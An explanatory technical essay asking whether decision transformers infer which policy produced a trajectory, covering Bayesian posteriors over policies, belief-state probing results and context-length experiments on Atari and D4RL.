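# Do decision transformers infer which policy produced a trajectory?

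## What is a decision transformer, and why call it an agent simulator?

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions by prediction. Its designers train it on recordings of other agents, such as game-playing programs or simulated robots, until it can predict what the recorded agent did next. To use it, they put the network in the agent's place and carry out whatever it predicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed the design in *Decision Transformer* as a simpler substitute for the usual algorithms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act to collect reward. The recordings often come from many agents whose skill varies widely, and the network's input doesn't identify which agent produced each one. Chen and colleagues suggested, in a single sentence that can be read in several ways, that the network might work this out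 from the earlier steps of the recording.

### Policies, trajectories and learning from recordings

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic setting as a loop. An agent uses its policy to choose an action based on its current picture of the situation, and the environment returns a new observation. In general, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation.

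An agent on a three-by-three board starts on a random square and moves one square at a time, receiving a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches the goal in the top-right corner. We can compare three such agents. The up-agent goes up whenever it can and otherwise right, the right-agent goes right whenever it can and otherwise up, and the beginner moves at random. The up-agent and the right-agent both take a shortest path from any square, so they earn the same total reward from the same starting square, though their routes can differ.

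A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run from start to finish. If the up-agent starts in the bottom-left corner, its trajectory contains the moves up, up, right, right and four rewards of −1. The return is the sum of the rewards, which here is −4.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a new agent finds out what works by trying actions in its environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline version as learning from previously collected data with no further collection. This is attractive in fields like healthcare, where trial and error on live cases is a bad idea. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. When the new policy would take an action that the behaviour policy did not, the reward that would have followed is unknown, as Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) point out in *An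 Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) treats the behaviour policy itself as unknown to the learner.

The simplest way to use such recordings is behaviour cloning, which means training a classifier to predict the recorded action from the state. The model can only be as good as the data, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses this dependence. Suppose we train one model on the pooled recordings of all three agents. On the centre square, it will split most of its probability evenly between up and right and give the small remainder to the beginner's stray moves. This distribution matches the pooled data but doesn't match any of the three agents.

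### How a decision transformer works

Chen and colleagues kept the prediction task and added an input. They wanted the model to choose actions in light of the reward still to come, so they replaced each recorded reward with the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the run:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A trajectory then becomes a sequence in a fixed order, with return-to-go, state and action repeating:

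τ = (R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

The up-agent's run from the bottom-left corner reads: −4, bottom-left, up; −3, middle-left, up; −2, top-left, right; −1, top-middle, right.

The model processes this sequence with a GPT-type transformer, the architecture used in language models. Separate learned linear layers convert the returns, states and actions into vectors, though for video games a small image-processing network handles the states. The model then adds a time-step vector to each item's vector, using the same one for all three items in a step. The transformer's layers pass information between positions by attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over itself and the positions before it, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A mask blocks later positions, so the model can't see the action it is supposed to predict.

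The network receives only the most recent K steps, which makes 3K items. Chen and colleagues used K = 30 for most of their Atari games and K = 50 for Pong.

For training, they draw windows of K consecutive steps from the recordings. At the position of each state the network outputs a prediction of the action that followed. With a discrete set of actions, the loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over the window:

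L = −(1/K) Σₜ log p(aₜ | R̂₁…R̂ₜ, s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

where the indices count steps within the window. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, they use the squared error instead. Squared error has a consequence for mixed data. If half the agents who might be acting push a joint forward by one unit and the other half push it back by one, the prediction with the lowest expected error is zero, which no agent ever did. A model with some way of telling the agents apart would do better.

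Neither loss has a term for maximizing reward. A decision transformer is behaviour cloning with an extra input and a memory, and it uses the reward only to help predict the action.

That number changes its status at run time. In training, the return-to-go is a fact read off a finished recording. When the model acts, the future has not happened yet, so the user supplies a target. The loop then goes as follows:

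1. The user sets the target return, and the environment supplies the starting state.
2. The network predicts an action, and the program carries it out.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, appends the new items to the sequence, and drops anything older than K steps.
5. The loop repeats from step 2 until the run ends.

On the small board, a user who wants a shortest path from the bottom-left corner asks for −4. The first move earns −1, and the return-to-go becomes −4 − (−1) = −3, as in the up-agent's recording. If the user asks for −12 from the same corner, only the beginner's recordings fit, so a well-trained network should wander. The network may not achieve the requested return, and choosing a good target can take work. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* counts the target return as a setting that adds considerably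 to the tuning when its right value is unknown.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a graph on which the recorded agent walks at random. The reward is −1 everywhere except at a goal node. The model was trained only on these walks, but it produced shortest paths when the highest possible return was requested at each node. On standard tests with simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, the leading conventional method in their comparison, and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

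### Why the recordings mix policies

The easiest way to collect many trajectories is to save everything an agent does while it is learning. Joseph Bloom made the training data for *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) this way. He would have preferred to sample agents of chosen quality, but storing the learning agent's trajectories was much quicker.

Agarwal and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They trained five agents on each of 60 Atari games and stored every step, about 50 million per agent. Each file includes samples from every policy the agent had during training, from an untrained network to a competent one. Chen and colleagues trained their Atari models on one per cent of this data, or 500,000 steps per game, for four games. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) correctly describes this kind of replay data as the output of multiple policies,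 but there is no sharp line between them, because they are successive versions of one agent whose policy shifts a little with every update.

The robot recordings in the benchmark collection D4RL (*Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning*) are cleaner. For the "medium" sets, Fu and colleagues stopped a learner's training early and recorded a million steps from the half-trained policy, which Chen and colleagues put at about a third of an expert's score. The "medium-replay" sets hold everything the learner did on the way to that level. Fu and colleagues built the "medium-expert" sets to test algorithms on mixtures of policies, combining equal amounts of suboptimal and expert recordings. The version that Chen and colleagues used has a million steps from each of two policies. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) still uses medium-expert data, along with "full-replay"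 sets that follow a learner from random exploration to convergence.

D4RL's data varies in goals as well as skill. In its maze tasks, a single controller heads for one randomly chosen goal after another and keeps track of the waypoints it has passed. Even with only one controller, earlier steps help predict the next move because they are evidence of where the controller is going.

None of the inputs to a decision transformer names the policy. It receives returns-to-go, states, actions and time steps. The information does exist, since, as *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) mentions, the D4RL files for single policies come with the parameters of the policy that generated them. The decision transformer simply has no slot for it. In the language of statistics the policy is a latent variable, a fact that shapes the data without appearing in them. (In a plain "medium" set there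 is one policy throughout, and so nothing to identify.)

### From simulators to agent simulators

The word "simulator" comes from a discussion of language models. Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted possible AIs into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* recounts how a writer called Janus argued in the September 2022 essay "Simulators" that models like GPT are none of these. On Janus's view, a network that has learned to continue text can continue the words of a scheming character or a saintly one equally well. Janus sees the goals as belonging to the character, and the network as more like the rule that determines what happens next.

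Bloom extended the idea to recorded behaviour. His first post described decision transformers as both simulators and reinforcement-learning agents, because requesting a different return yields an agent of different quality. In a follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, he introduced the term "agent simulator". He called Gato a generalist agent simulator and wrote that it is not an agent, or at least no more of one than GPT-4 is.

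Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) presented in *A Generalist Agent*, is a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Its training fits Bloom's description well. Reed and colleagues trained it to predict text and the logged actions of specialist agents, one token at a time, with no reward in the objective. Gato has no return-to-go either, and is steered by a prompt instead. In training, they began a quarter of the sequences with an excerpt from an episode by the same source agent on the same task. At test time, they prompt it by default with a successful demonstration. Their stated purpose was to show the model which task it faced, but such an excerpt also reveals which agent produced it.

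It is less clear how much we can conclude from the label "agent simulator". Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80 per cent of the expert's return, so Gato had few bad players to learn from. Gato behaves like an agent when it stacks blocks. Bloom's point is that the model produces this behaviour by reproducing whatever sort of agent fits its context, and would reproduce a different sort in a different context.

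Decision transformers are called "agent" simulators because they simulate the agent but not its environment. Chen and colleagues trained their network to predict only actions, having found that predicting states and returns as well did not improve performance. The environment therefore has to supply each new state. The trajectory transformer, which Janner, Li and Levine (2021) published at about the same time in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, is trained to maximize the summed log-probabilities of states, actions and rewards. This lets it simulate whole future trajectories, and Janner and colleagues use it to plan by generating many continuations and keeping those with the highest predicted reward. Bloom remarks in a footnote that a decision transformer that also predicted states and rewards would have been a simulator rather than just an agent simulator.

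The term "agent simulator" describes what a network can produce. A network could fit the term by conditioning only on the requested return, without using the history to infer which policy is acting.

### The 2021 hypothesis and three ways to read it

Chen and colleagues found that their Atari scores fell when the network received only the current step, although in these games the current state (several frames stacked together) is supposed to be enough to choose an action. To explain this, they offered "one hypothesis": when a model represents a distribution of policies, "the context allows the transformer to identify which policy generated the actions". They thought this might lead to better learning or smoother training.

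The idea is reasonable, because a state that is enough for acting well may not be enough for predicting what another agent did. On the centre square of the small board, up and right are equally good moves, so a complete description of the square does not show which one the recorded agent took. The previous move more or less shows this, because the up-agent arrives from below and the right-agent from the left. The requested return doesn't help distinguish them, since both agents earn the same.

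But "identify" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is about behaviour. After an upward move, the model assigns more probability to up, as it would if it had inferred that the up-agent was acting. But the simple rule "repeat the last move unless there is a wall in the way" would also pass this test. It predicts both competent agents perfectly after their opening move, without identifying which agent is acting.

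A stronger claim is that the network's activations encode which policy produced the trajectory. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. If the probe can distinguish the up-agent's runs from the right-agent's, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The last move is part of the input, so the activations will probably contain traces of it either way.

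The strongest claim is that the network predicts up *because* its activations mark the agent as the up-agent. To test this causal claim, a researcher has to leave the visible history unchanged and overwrite the activations that mark the up-agent with those that mark the right-agent. If the claim is true, the prediction on the centre square should change from up to right.

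## What must an ideal predictor infer about the policy?

Probability theory determines how the best possible predictor would use the recordings, whether or not a network trained on them identifies policies. Suppose this predictor is given every policy that contributed to the recordings and how often each one appears, but not which policy produced its input trajectory.

### The posterior over policies

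We can treat each recording as the result of two steps. The first step draws a policy π at random from the pool with probability p(π), the share of the recordings that π supplied. In the second step, π acts until the run ends. *InfoGAIL* (2017) uses nearly the same model for expert demonstrations that vary in skill and strategy.

Let ρ(s₁) be the probability that a run starts in state s₁, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after action a in state s. The policy π then produces the history h = (s₁, a₁, s₂, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) with probability

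p(h | π) = ρ(s₁) ∏ₖ π(aₖ | sₖ) P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)

where k runs from 1 to t − 1. Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior, the probability of each policy given the history:

p(π | h) = p(π) p(h | π) / Σ_π′ p(π′) p(h | π′)

The starting probability and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. They multiply the numerator and every term of the denominator, so they cancel:

p(π | h) ∝ p(π) ∏ₖ π(aₖ | sₖ)

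The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The predictor therefore needs to know how each agent acts, but it can tell them apart without knowing how the environment works. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the same product and notes that imitators don't have to learn the environment's dynamics. Its version also covers policies that depend on the whole history, not just the current state. It counts only actions that the demonstrator chose, which matters once the model chooses actions itself.

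The cancellation has conditions. All the agents must face the same environment and start from the same distribution of states. The predictor must also see the run from its beginning, which a decision transformer with a window of K steps often doesn't. If the window opens mid-run, the agent's own earlier actions brought it to the first visible state, so the probability of that state depends on the policy and stays in the formula. An ideal predictor would use it. But it is a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the policy without describing how the policy chooses actions. (The return-to-go adds one more factor, which concerns the future and not the past.)

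To predict the next action, the predictor averages the policies, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(a | h) = Σ_π p(π | h) π(a | sₜ)

No forecast has a lower expected cross-entropy loss than this average. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) shows why for sequences in general: any predictor's expected loss equals the loss of this average plus a penalty for differing from it, and the penalty is zero only when the two agree. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) stresses that this is the optimum for infinite data and capacity. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the same mixture.

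A predictor could instead pick the most probable policy and follow it alone. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) found that keeping the full posterior gave a modest gain over this approach. The difference is largest when the evidence is nearly balanced between policies.

### A careful agent and a noisy one

Suppose every situation has one right action. A careful agent takes it with probability 0.9 and a noisy agent with probability 0.6. One third of the recordings come from the careful agent and two thirds from the noisy one.

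Before seeing any action, the ideal predictor assigns the correct action a probability of 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.70. The agent then acts correctly. The careful agent's weight becomes 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30 and the noisy agent's becomes 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40, so the probability that the agent is the careful one is 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. The probability that the next action is correct is therefore 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.73. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

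| Actions seen so far | Probability of the careful agent | Probability that the next action is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| One right | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Three right | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Five right | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Five right, then one mistake | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The mistake changes the probabilities so much because the noisy agent is four times as likely to make one, so each mistake divides the odds on the careful agent by 4. A right action is only 1.5 times as likely from the careful agent, so it multiplies those odds by 1.5, and it takes between three and four right actions to offset one mistake. After the mistake, the two agents are almost equally probable. The ideal predictor then gives a right action a probability of 0.75, while a predictor that followed only the likelier agent would give it 0.6.

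The order of the actions makes no difference here. With r right actions and m mistakes, the logarithm of the odds is

ln(1/2) + 0.405 r − 1.386 m

A network could compute this with a weighted count and a squashing function, without anything resembling a list of agents. Feder and Urbanke propose that transformers imitate ideal prediction in roughly this way, with attention selecting and adding up the relevant past observations and the feed-forward layers learning to convert the totals into a forecast.

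### What sets the speed of identification

The careful agent doesn't always act correctly, so the odds move up and down. Their average movement per step, on a logarithmic scale, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in the current state:

D(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σₐ π₁(a | s) ln [π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)]

Here π₁ is the policy that is acting. When the careful agent acts, the average gain in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.23 per step. When the noisy agent acts, the log-odds move the other way by 0.31 per step on average. If the careful agent starts with a probability of one third, the average log-odds reach 99 per cent confidence in it after about 23 steps, though single runs vary a lot. The noisy agent, which starts at two thirds, takes about 13 steps. Both would fit within the 30 steps that Chen and colleagues gave their Atari models, but agents that differ less would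 take longer to tell apart.

The divergence also depends on which squares the agents visit. On the small board from the previous section, the up-agent and the right-agent choose different moves on four squares, including the centre. If we leave out the beginner, one move from any of those squares shows which agent is acting. Both agents go right on the top row and up in the right-hand column, so we can't tell them apart from a run that begins in the top-left corner, however long the window is.

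The value of history for predicting an action is the drop in expected loss when the predictor sees the earlier steps as well as the current state. If the policy is the only hidden fact and policies depend only on the current state, this drop can't exceed the gain from being told the policy. That gain is zero wherever the policies agree, so failing to infer the policy there doesn't make the prediction worse.

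History also doesn't improve prediction when the current state already identifies the agent. If every run on the board starts in the bottom-left corner, the up-agent travels along the left edge and the right-agent along the bottom, and they share no squares between the start and the goal. The next move depends heavily on which agent is acting, but the agent's position reveals which one it is, so a model given one step predicts as well as a model given thirty.

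Between these extremes the gain can be small. In the careful-and-noisy example, the expected loss is 0.611 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) without any history, and 0.557 nats when the predictor is given the agent's identity. Perfect identification therefore lowers the loss by only about 9 per cent, so a network could identify policies quite well with little effect on its training loss.

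A predictor can forecast an agent's actions perfectly without ever learning which policy the agent follows. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied the same product of action probabilities as a way for one agent to model another. They proved that the predictions become correct in the long run if the true policy is among the candidates, has a positive prior and stays fixed. In one of their examples, an opponent cooperates until it is provoked, and after each provocation it switches permanently to defection with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. Both types behave identically after the switch, so the observer can predict every later action but will never be certain which type it faces.

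The requirement that the policy stays fixed matters because replay data come from learners whose policies keep changing. Albrecht and colleagues show how the formula can fail with an opponent that switches at random between always playing A and always playing B. Once it has played both, the candidates "always A" and "always B" each have probability zero, and the posterior is undefined. Adding the action probabilities instead of multiplying them fixes this case but breaks others. An ideal predictor of the recordings avoids the problem by including "switches between A and B" among its candidates, but the longer list makes the inference harder.

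### What happens to the loss as context grows

In a mixed dataset, a single policy produced each trajectory, so the trajectory's statistics differ from those of the whole dataset. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) analysed this situation for sequence-predicting networks of any architecture. At the lowest possible training loss, the expected loss at each position equals the uncertainty about the next item given everything before it. If the source's statistics don't depend on position, this uncertainty cannot grow along the sequence. A well-trained predictor's average loss must therefore fall as the context reveals the source.

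Trajectories don't quite meet that condition. An agent may cross an empty corridor before reaching a difficult junction, so even an ideal predictor's loss can rise along the trajectory. At any fixed step, though, seeing more of the past still can't raise the ideal predictor's expected loss.

Riechers and colleagues tested the theory with coins. They produced each training sequence by taking one coin from a bag of N coins with evenly spaced biases and flipping it repeatedly. When they gave a trained transformer sequences from a fair coin, its loss rose before it fell, as the theory predicts. With three coins, which land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the ideal predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2, which is exactly right for the fair coin. One head makes the third coin more likely and raises the forecast to 0.58, which is less accurate for the fair coin, but the average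 loss over all the coins still falls. So a temporary rise in loss on one agent's runs isn't evidence against policy identification.

How quickly the excess loss shrinks depends on the number of coins. With only a few, the excess loss on the fair coin eventually shrinks exponentially. With very many, the average excess after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so it halves only when the number of flips doubles. If policies behave like coins, a predictor should quickly identify the policy in D4RL's medium-expert datasets, which contain only two. In replay data, neighbouring versions of the learner are hard to distinguish, but confusing them adds little loss.

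Some differences are much easier to spot. In another of their experiments, half the sequences mention only a Mr. Dursley and the other half only a Mr. Wonka, so the first mention of either name shows which half a sequence belongs to. Transformers can use this information through induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and have no attention, reached almost the same loss by some other means. A fall in loss therefore shows that a network uses its context, but not how.

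Feder and Urbanke ran an experiment even closer to the careful and noisy agents. They trained one transformer on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. On sequences from the first kind of coin, the first model's total loss over 256 flips was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two ideal predictors with the corresponding priors, the difference is 2.290 bits. The first model had evidently learned which coins to expect as well as how to count heads. Feder and Urbanke add that matching losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior.

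### Do trained transformers carry such posteriors?

To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal activations. This line of work began with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on hidden Markov models, small random machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, which is the posterior over the machine's hidden states given the symbols so far. The residual stream in the title is the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

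Mess3, one of the machines Shai and colleagues used, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to a fifth of the data also reproduced it on held-out inputs. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the outputs collapsed to a point.

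For Mess3, the belief state is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. Any network that predicts well will contain those probabilities, so a linear probe can't distinguish them from a separately represented belief state. The careful-and-noisy example has the same problem. The forecast is always 0.6 plus 0.3 times the probability that the agent is the careful one, so a probe could recover that probability from the forecast alone.

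A second machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It avoids the problem because several of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between true belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.31 for next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to see this. The network had kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols. An ideal predictor of policies must also keep such distinctions, since two agents may act the same way in a corridor and then turn different ways at the next junction.

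However, tracking the hidden state of such a machine differs from identifying a policy, because the hidden state changes from symbol to symbol, while the policy normally stays the same for the whole run. Shai and colleagues suggest that a language model must infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in. But their experiments, on machines with three to five hidden states, covered only the second kind of inference. They also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

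In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the joint behaviour of artificial agents that respond to each other. They found a separate belief state for each agent in its own part of the activations, with an R² of at least 0.992. Overwriting one agent's belief with a belief from another sequence moved the forecast about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied, so the network used these representations, although such steering worked less well for some other processes. The representations track each agent's current internal state, under rules that never changed during training, and not which of several possible agents is present.

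The same kind of structure appears in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models' forecasts improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. Linear probes on later activations recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, next-symbol probabilities could not fully explain the probes' performance. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the forecasts moved towards those implied by the new beliefs. Random beliefs had no such effect.

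Balcells and colleagues distinguish identifying the machine that produced a sequence from tracking that machine's hidden state. Identifying the machine resembles identifying a policy, but their main probes start after the forecasts have levelled off, when they expect this identification to be largely complete. They also selected machines that the models predict well, and they acknowledge that the interventions may work through the part of the belief that concerns the next symbol.

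*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how Llama 3.2 infers a fixed source, which is more like recognising an agent. The prompts are random numbers from a normal distribution, and after about a hundred numbers the model has roughly learned the distribution. Its activations encode the mean and spread it has inferred, but the representation appears to be curved, and standard linear accounts might not describe it adequately. If a linear probe failed to find the policy, that would then be weak evidence that the information is missing.

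### Where the ideal predictor stops being a guide

This mathematics describes the best forecast on data like the training data, and a finite network may fall short of it systematically. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each symbol stood for a hidden pair of values that evolved independently, and the pairing changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of an ideal predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for an ideal predictor that accounts for them. A small decision transformer could likewise learn a simpler model of its data that blends the agents or recognises only some of them.

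The theory is less informative about unfamiliar data, because training doesn't constrain what a network does after a history that no recorded agent would have produced. Sometimes the network still acts like the ideal predictor for its training data. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols of a familiar type of source, that predictor's assumptions became wrong, and its excess loss after 1,024 symbols was 2.299 bits. The transformer's was 2.309 bits. This is one result on synthetic sequences, so it doesn't show how a decision transformer would respond to a new player.

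Even an ideal predictor can do badly with a policy that was not in its training data. Suppose we add an agent that takes the right action 75 per cent of the time to the careful and noisy ones after training. Its mistakes outweigh its successes in the formula, so the probability that the predictor assigns to the noisy agent gradually approaches 1. Its forecast of a right action falls from 0.70, which was close to the true 0.75, to 0.60.

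## Does a longer history help because it identifies the policy?

An ideal predictor uses the earlier steps of a run to work out which agent is probably acting. The first evidence that decision transformers might do the same came from comparing game scores. Chen and colleagues trained their network on the four Atari games with its full window, and again with K = 1, which left it only the current return-to-go and state. The scores are averaged over three random seeds and scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player.

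| Game | History and return | Return only (K = 1) | History only (behaviour cloning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 13.6 | 17.3 |

The last column comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which Chen and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning transformer that receives no return-to-go. It had the same architecture and hyperparameters as the decision transformer, including a context length of 30 steps, or 50 in Pong.

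On this data, history looks more useful than the return. In all four games, history without the return gave a higher score than the return without history. The difference is largest in Pong, where the return without history scored 2.5, which means losing by about 20 points in a game to 21, and history without the return scored 85.2, which means winning by about 10.

It is hard to say by how much without the score of a network with neither input, and Chen and colleagues mention only that a feedforward network with K = 1 did worse than the cloning transformer. The results also come from only three seeds. The Breakout scores of 267.5 and 138.9 have standard deviations of 97.5 and 61.7, and the differences in Qbert are much smaller than the variation between seeds.

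Policy identification is also a claim about prediction, but these results are game scores. When the network plays, the history consists of its own moves, so there is no recorded agent to identify. Identification could still raise the score, either because a network that can tell beginners from experts learns each of them better, or because a good run so far leads it to continue like a good player. Prediction loss at each window length would have been a more direct test. Scores can't replace that test, because Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found in *RvS* that the loss on held-out data was only loosely related to performance in a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

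### The benefit mostly disappears on simulated robots

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) varied the context length on Atari and the D4RL robots in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* On Atari, history helped, and the average score peaked at 64 steps. On D4RL, they found no benefit from seeing more than one step.

The Atari peak needs some care because it is an average over the same four games and mostly reflects Breakout, where scores are above 200, compared with around 2 in Seaquest. In the game-by-game results on fully mixed data, Breakout scores were close to flat as the window grew from 30 to 48 steps, moving between 213 and 263 with standard deviations of 50 or more.

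If a longer history helps by identifying the policy, it should help on D4RL's "medium-expert" data, which mix two policies. But scores on those data changed by only about two points for all three robots as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps. The clearest gain came on the "medium" data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the score rose from 67.6 at 10 steps to 85.5 at 60. A single half-trained policy produced all of that data, so there were no different policies to tell apart.

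This is evidence against identification as the general reason history helps, but it doesn't show that the network fails to identify policies. Ten steps may already be enough to tell a half-trained robot from an expert. The return-to-go also separates the two, since their returns differ by a factor of about three, and the robot's posture may too. Even an ideal predictor with that information would gain little from a longer history.

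Other results on D4RL agree that history is dispensable there. Emmons and colleagues trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers on the current state and a desired outcome, with no history at all, and it was competitive with the decision transformer. In the maze tasks they supplied the goal location directly, which removes one of the things an imitator would otherwise have to infer from earlier steps. Chen and colleagues had themselves noticed that for plain behaviour cloning on D4RL, a feedforward network did better than a transformer, the opposite of what they saw on Atari. (Emmons and colleagues did not test Atari.)

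*How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The LSTM beat the transformer on pendulum-balancing tasks, but it also reads the history, so the comparison doesn't test whether history helps.

One of their results suggests that history can help a lot even when all the data comes from one policy. Trained on recordings from an expert that scored 1,000 on a simulated pendulum, the LSTM scored 985, the decision transformer 455, and a feedforward cloning network without history 62. The architectures differ in other ways too, and on a real pendulum the feedforward network balanced as well as the LSTM, so I would not put much weight on the exact gap.

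*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that past returns-to-go are redundant. Its model, which gives the transformer only observations and actions and feeds in the return signal separately, outperformed the original design on D4RL. This result fits the mathematics of the ideal predictor, in which the evidence about a policy comes from its actions in the states it visited. But it would also fit most other explanations of why history helps, because they too rely on past states and actions.

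### What else could the history supply?

A longer history may help because earlier steps reveal hidden state, meaning facts about the environment that the current state leaves out. For example, it takes two images of a ball to show which way it is moving. Unlike policy identification, this explanation predicts that history should help even when one policy produced all the data, and that it should stop helping once the current state is complete.

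In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) built a task in which the agent receives a list of instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order. All 10,000 training runs came from one perfect hand-written policy, so the history contains no information about which policy is acting, but the agent still needs it to recall the instructions. In the D4RL robot tasks, by contrast, the states are fully observed, including velocities, which would explain why history adds so little.

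Hidden state is a less convincing explanation for Atari. Each recorded state is a stack of four frames, which shows motion. The frames do leave some things out, because the games ran with "sticky actions", meaning that the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. But the recorded player was a network that also chose its moves from four stacked frames, so nothing hidden from those frames could have influenced its choice. Older frames can therefore improve an *ideal* forecast of that choice only by helping to identify which version of the player is acting.

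This is probably the best argument that identifying the policy could help on Atari. The return-to-go weakens it slightly, because hidden facts affect future reward and so can matter once that reward is an input. But the cloning transformer had no such input and still played well. The larger problem is that history might help a network trained on 500,000 steps in ways that an ideal predictor wouldn't need.

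Longer windows change the training as well as the input, and may make training easier. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 windows for three of the games. At that batch size, each update averages the loss over 3,840 predicted actions when K = 30, but only 128 when K = 1. The K = 1 network may therefore perform worse because it learned less during training.

The Pong scores make this more plausible. Chen and colleagues also trained a network to imitate only the best tenth of the Pong data, using the full 50-step window, and it scored 2.5, the same as the decision transformer with K = 1. So a network can score this low even with plenty of history, apparently because it had too little data. Emmons and colleagues found that network size and regularization mattered a lot for history-free models, and suggested that this might explain why earlier researchers had reached contradictory conclusions.

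If we train a network on long windows and then cut its history at run time, its score should drop if it uses history to identify the policy, but not if history only makes training easier. This test needs no retraining. The loss covers every position in the window, including the first, where the network sees a single step, so every decision transformer with K = 30 has already been trained to act without history. Chen and colleagues compared separately trained networks, and that comparison can't distinguish the two explanations.

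Imitation learning researchers have known for years that history can make an imitator worse, because the imitator can learn to copy the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and gives driving as an example. A driver's actions change rarely, so a program that always repeats the last recorded action predicts almost every step correctly. But it fails when the driver brakes or pulls away, which is when correct predictions matter most.

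The paper proposes that the problem occurs when successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily recover past actions from its input. A decision transformer always meets the second condition because its input includes past actions. Removing them might not be enough, because imitators can also infer them from observations. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that imitators commonly learn to reconstruct past actions from successive observations. It also lists several earlier studies in which cloning from a history performed worse than cloning from a single observation.

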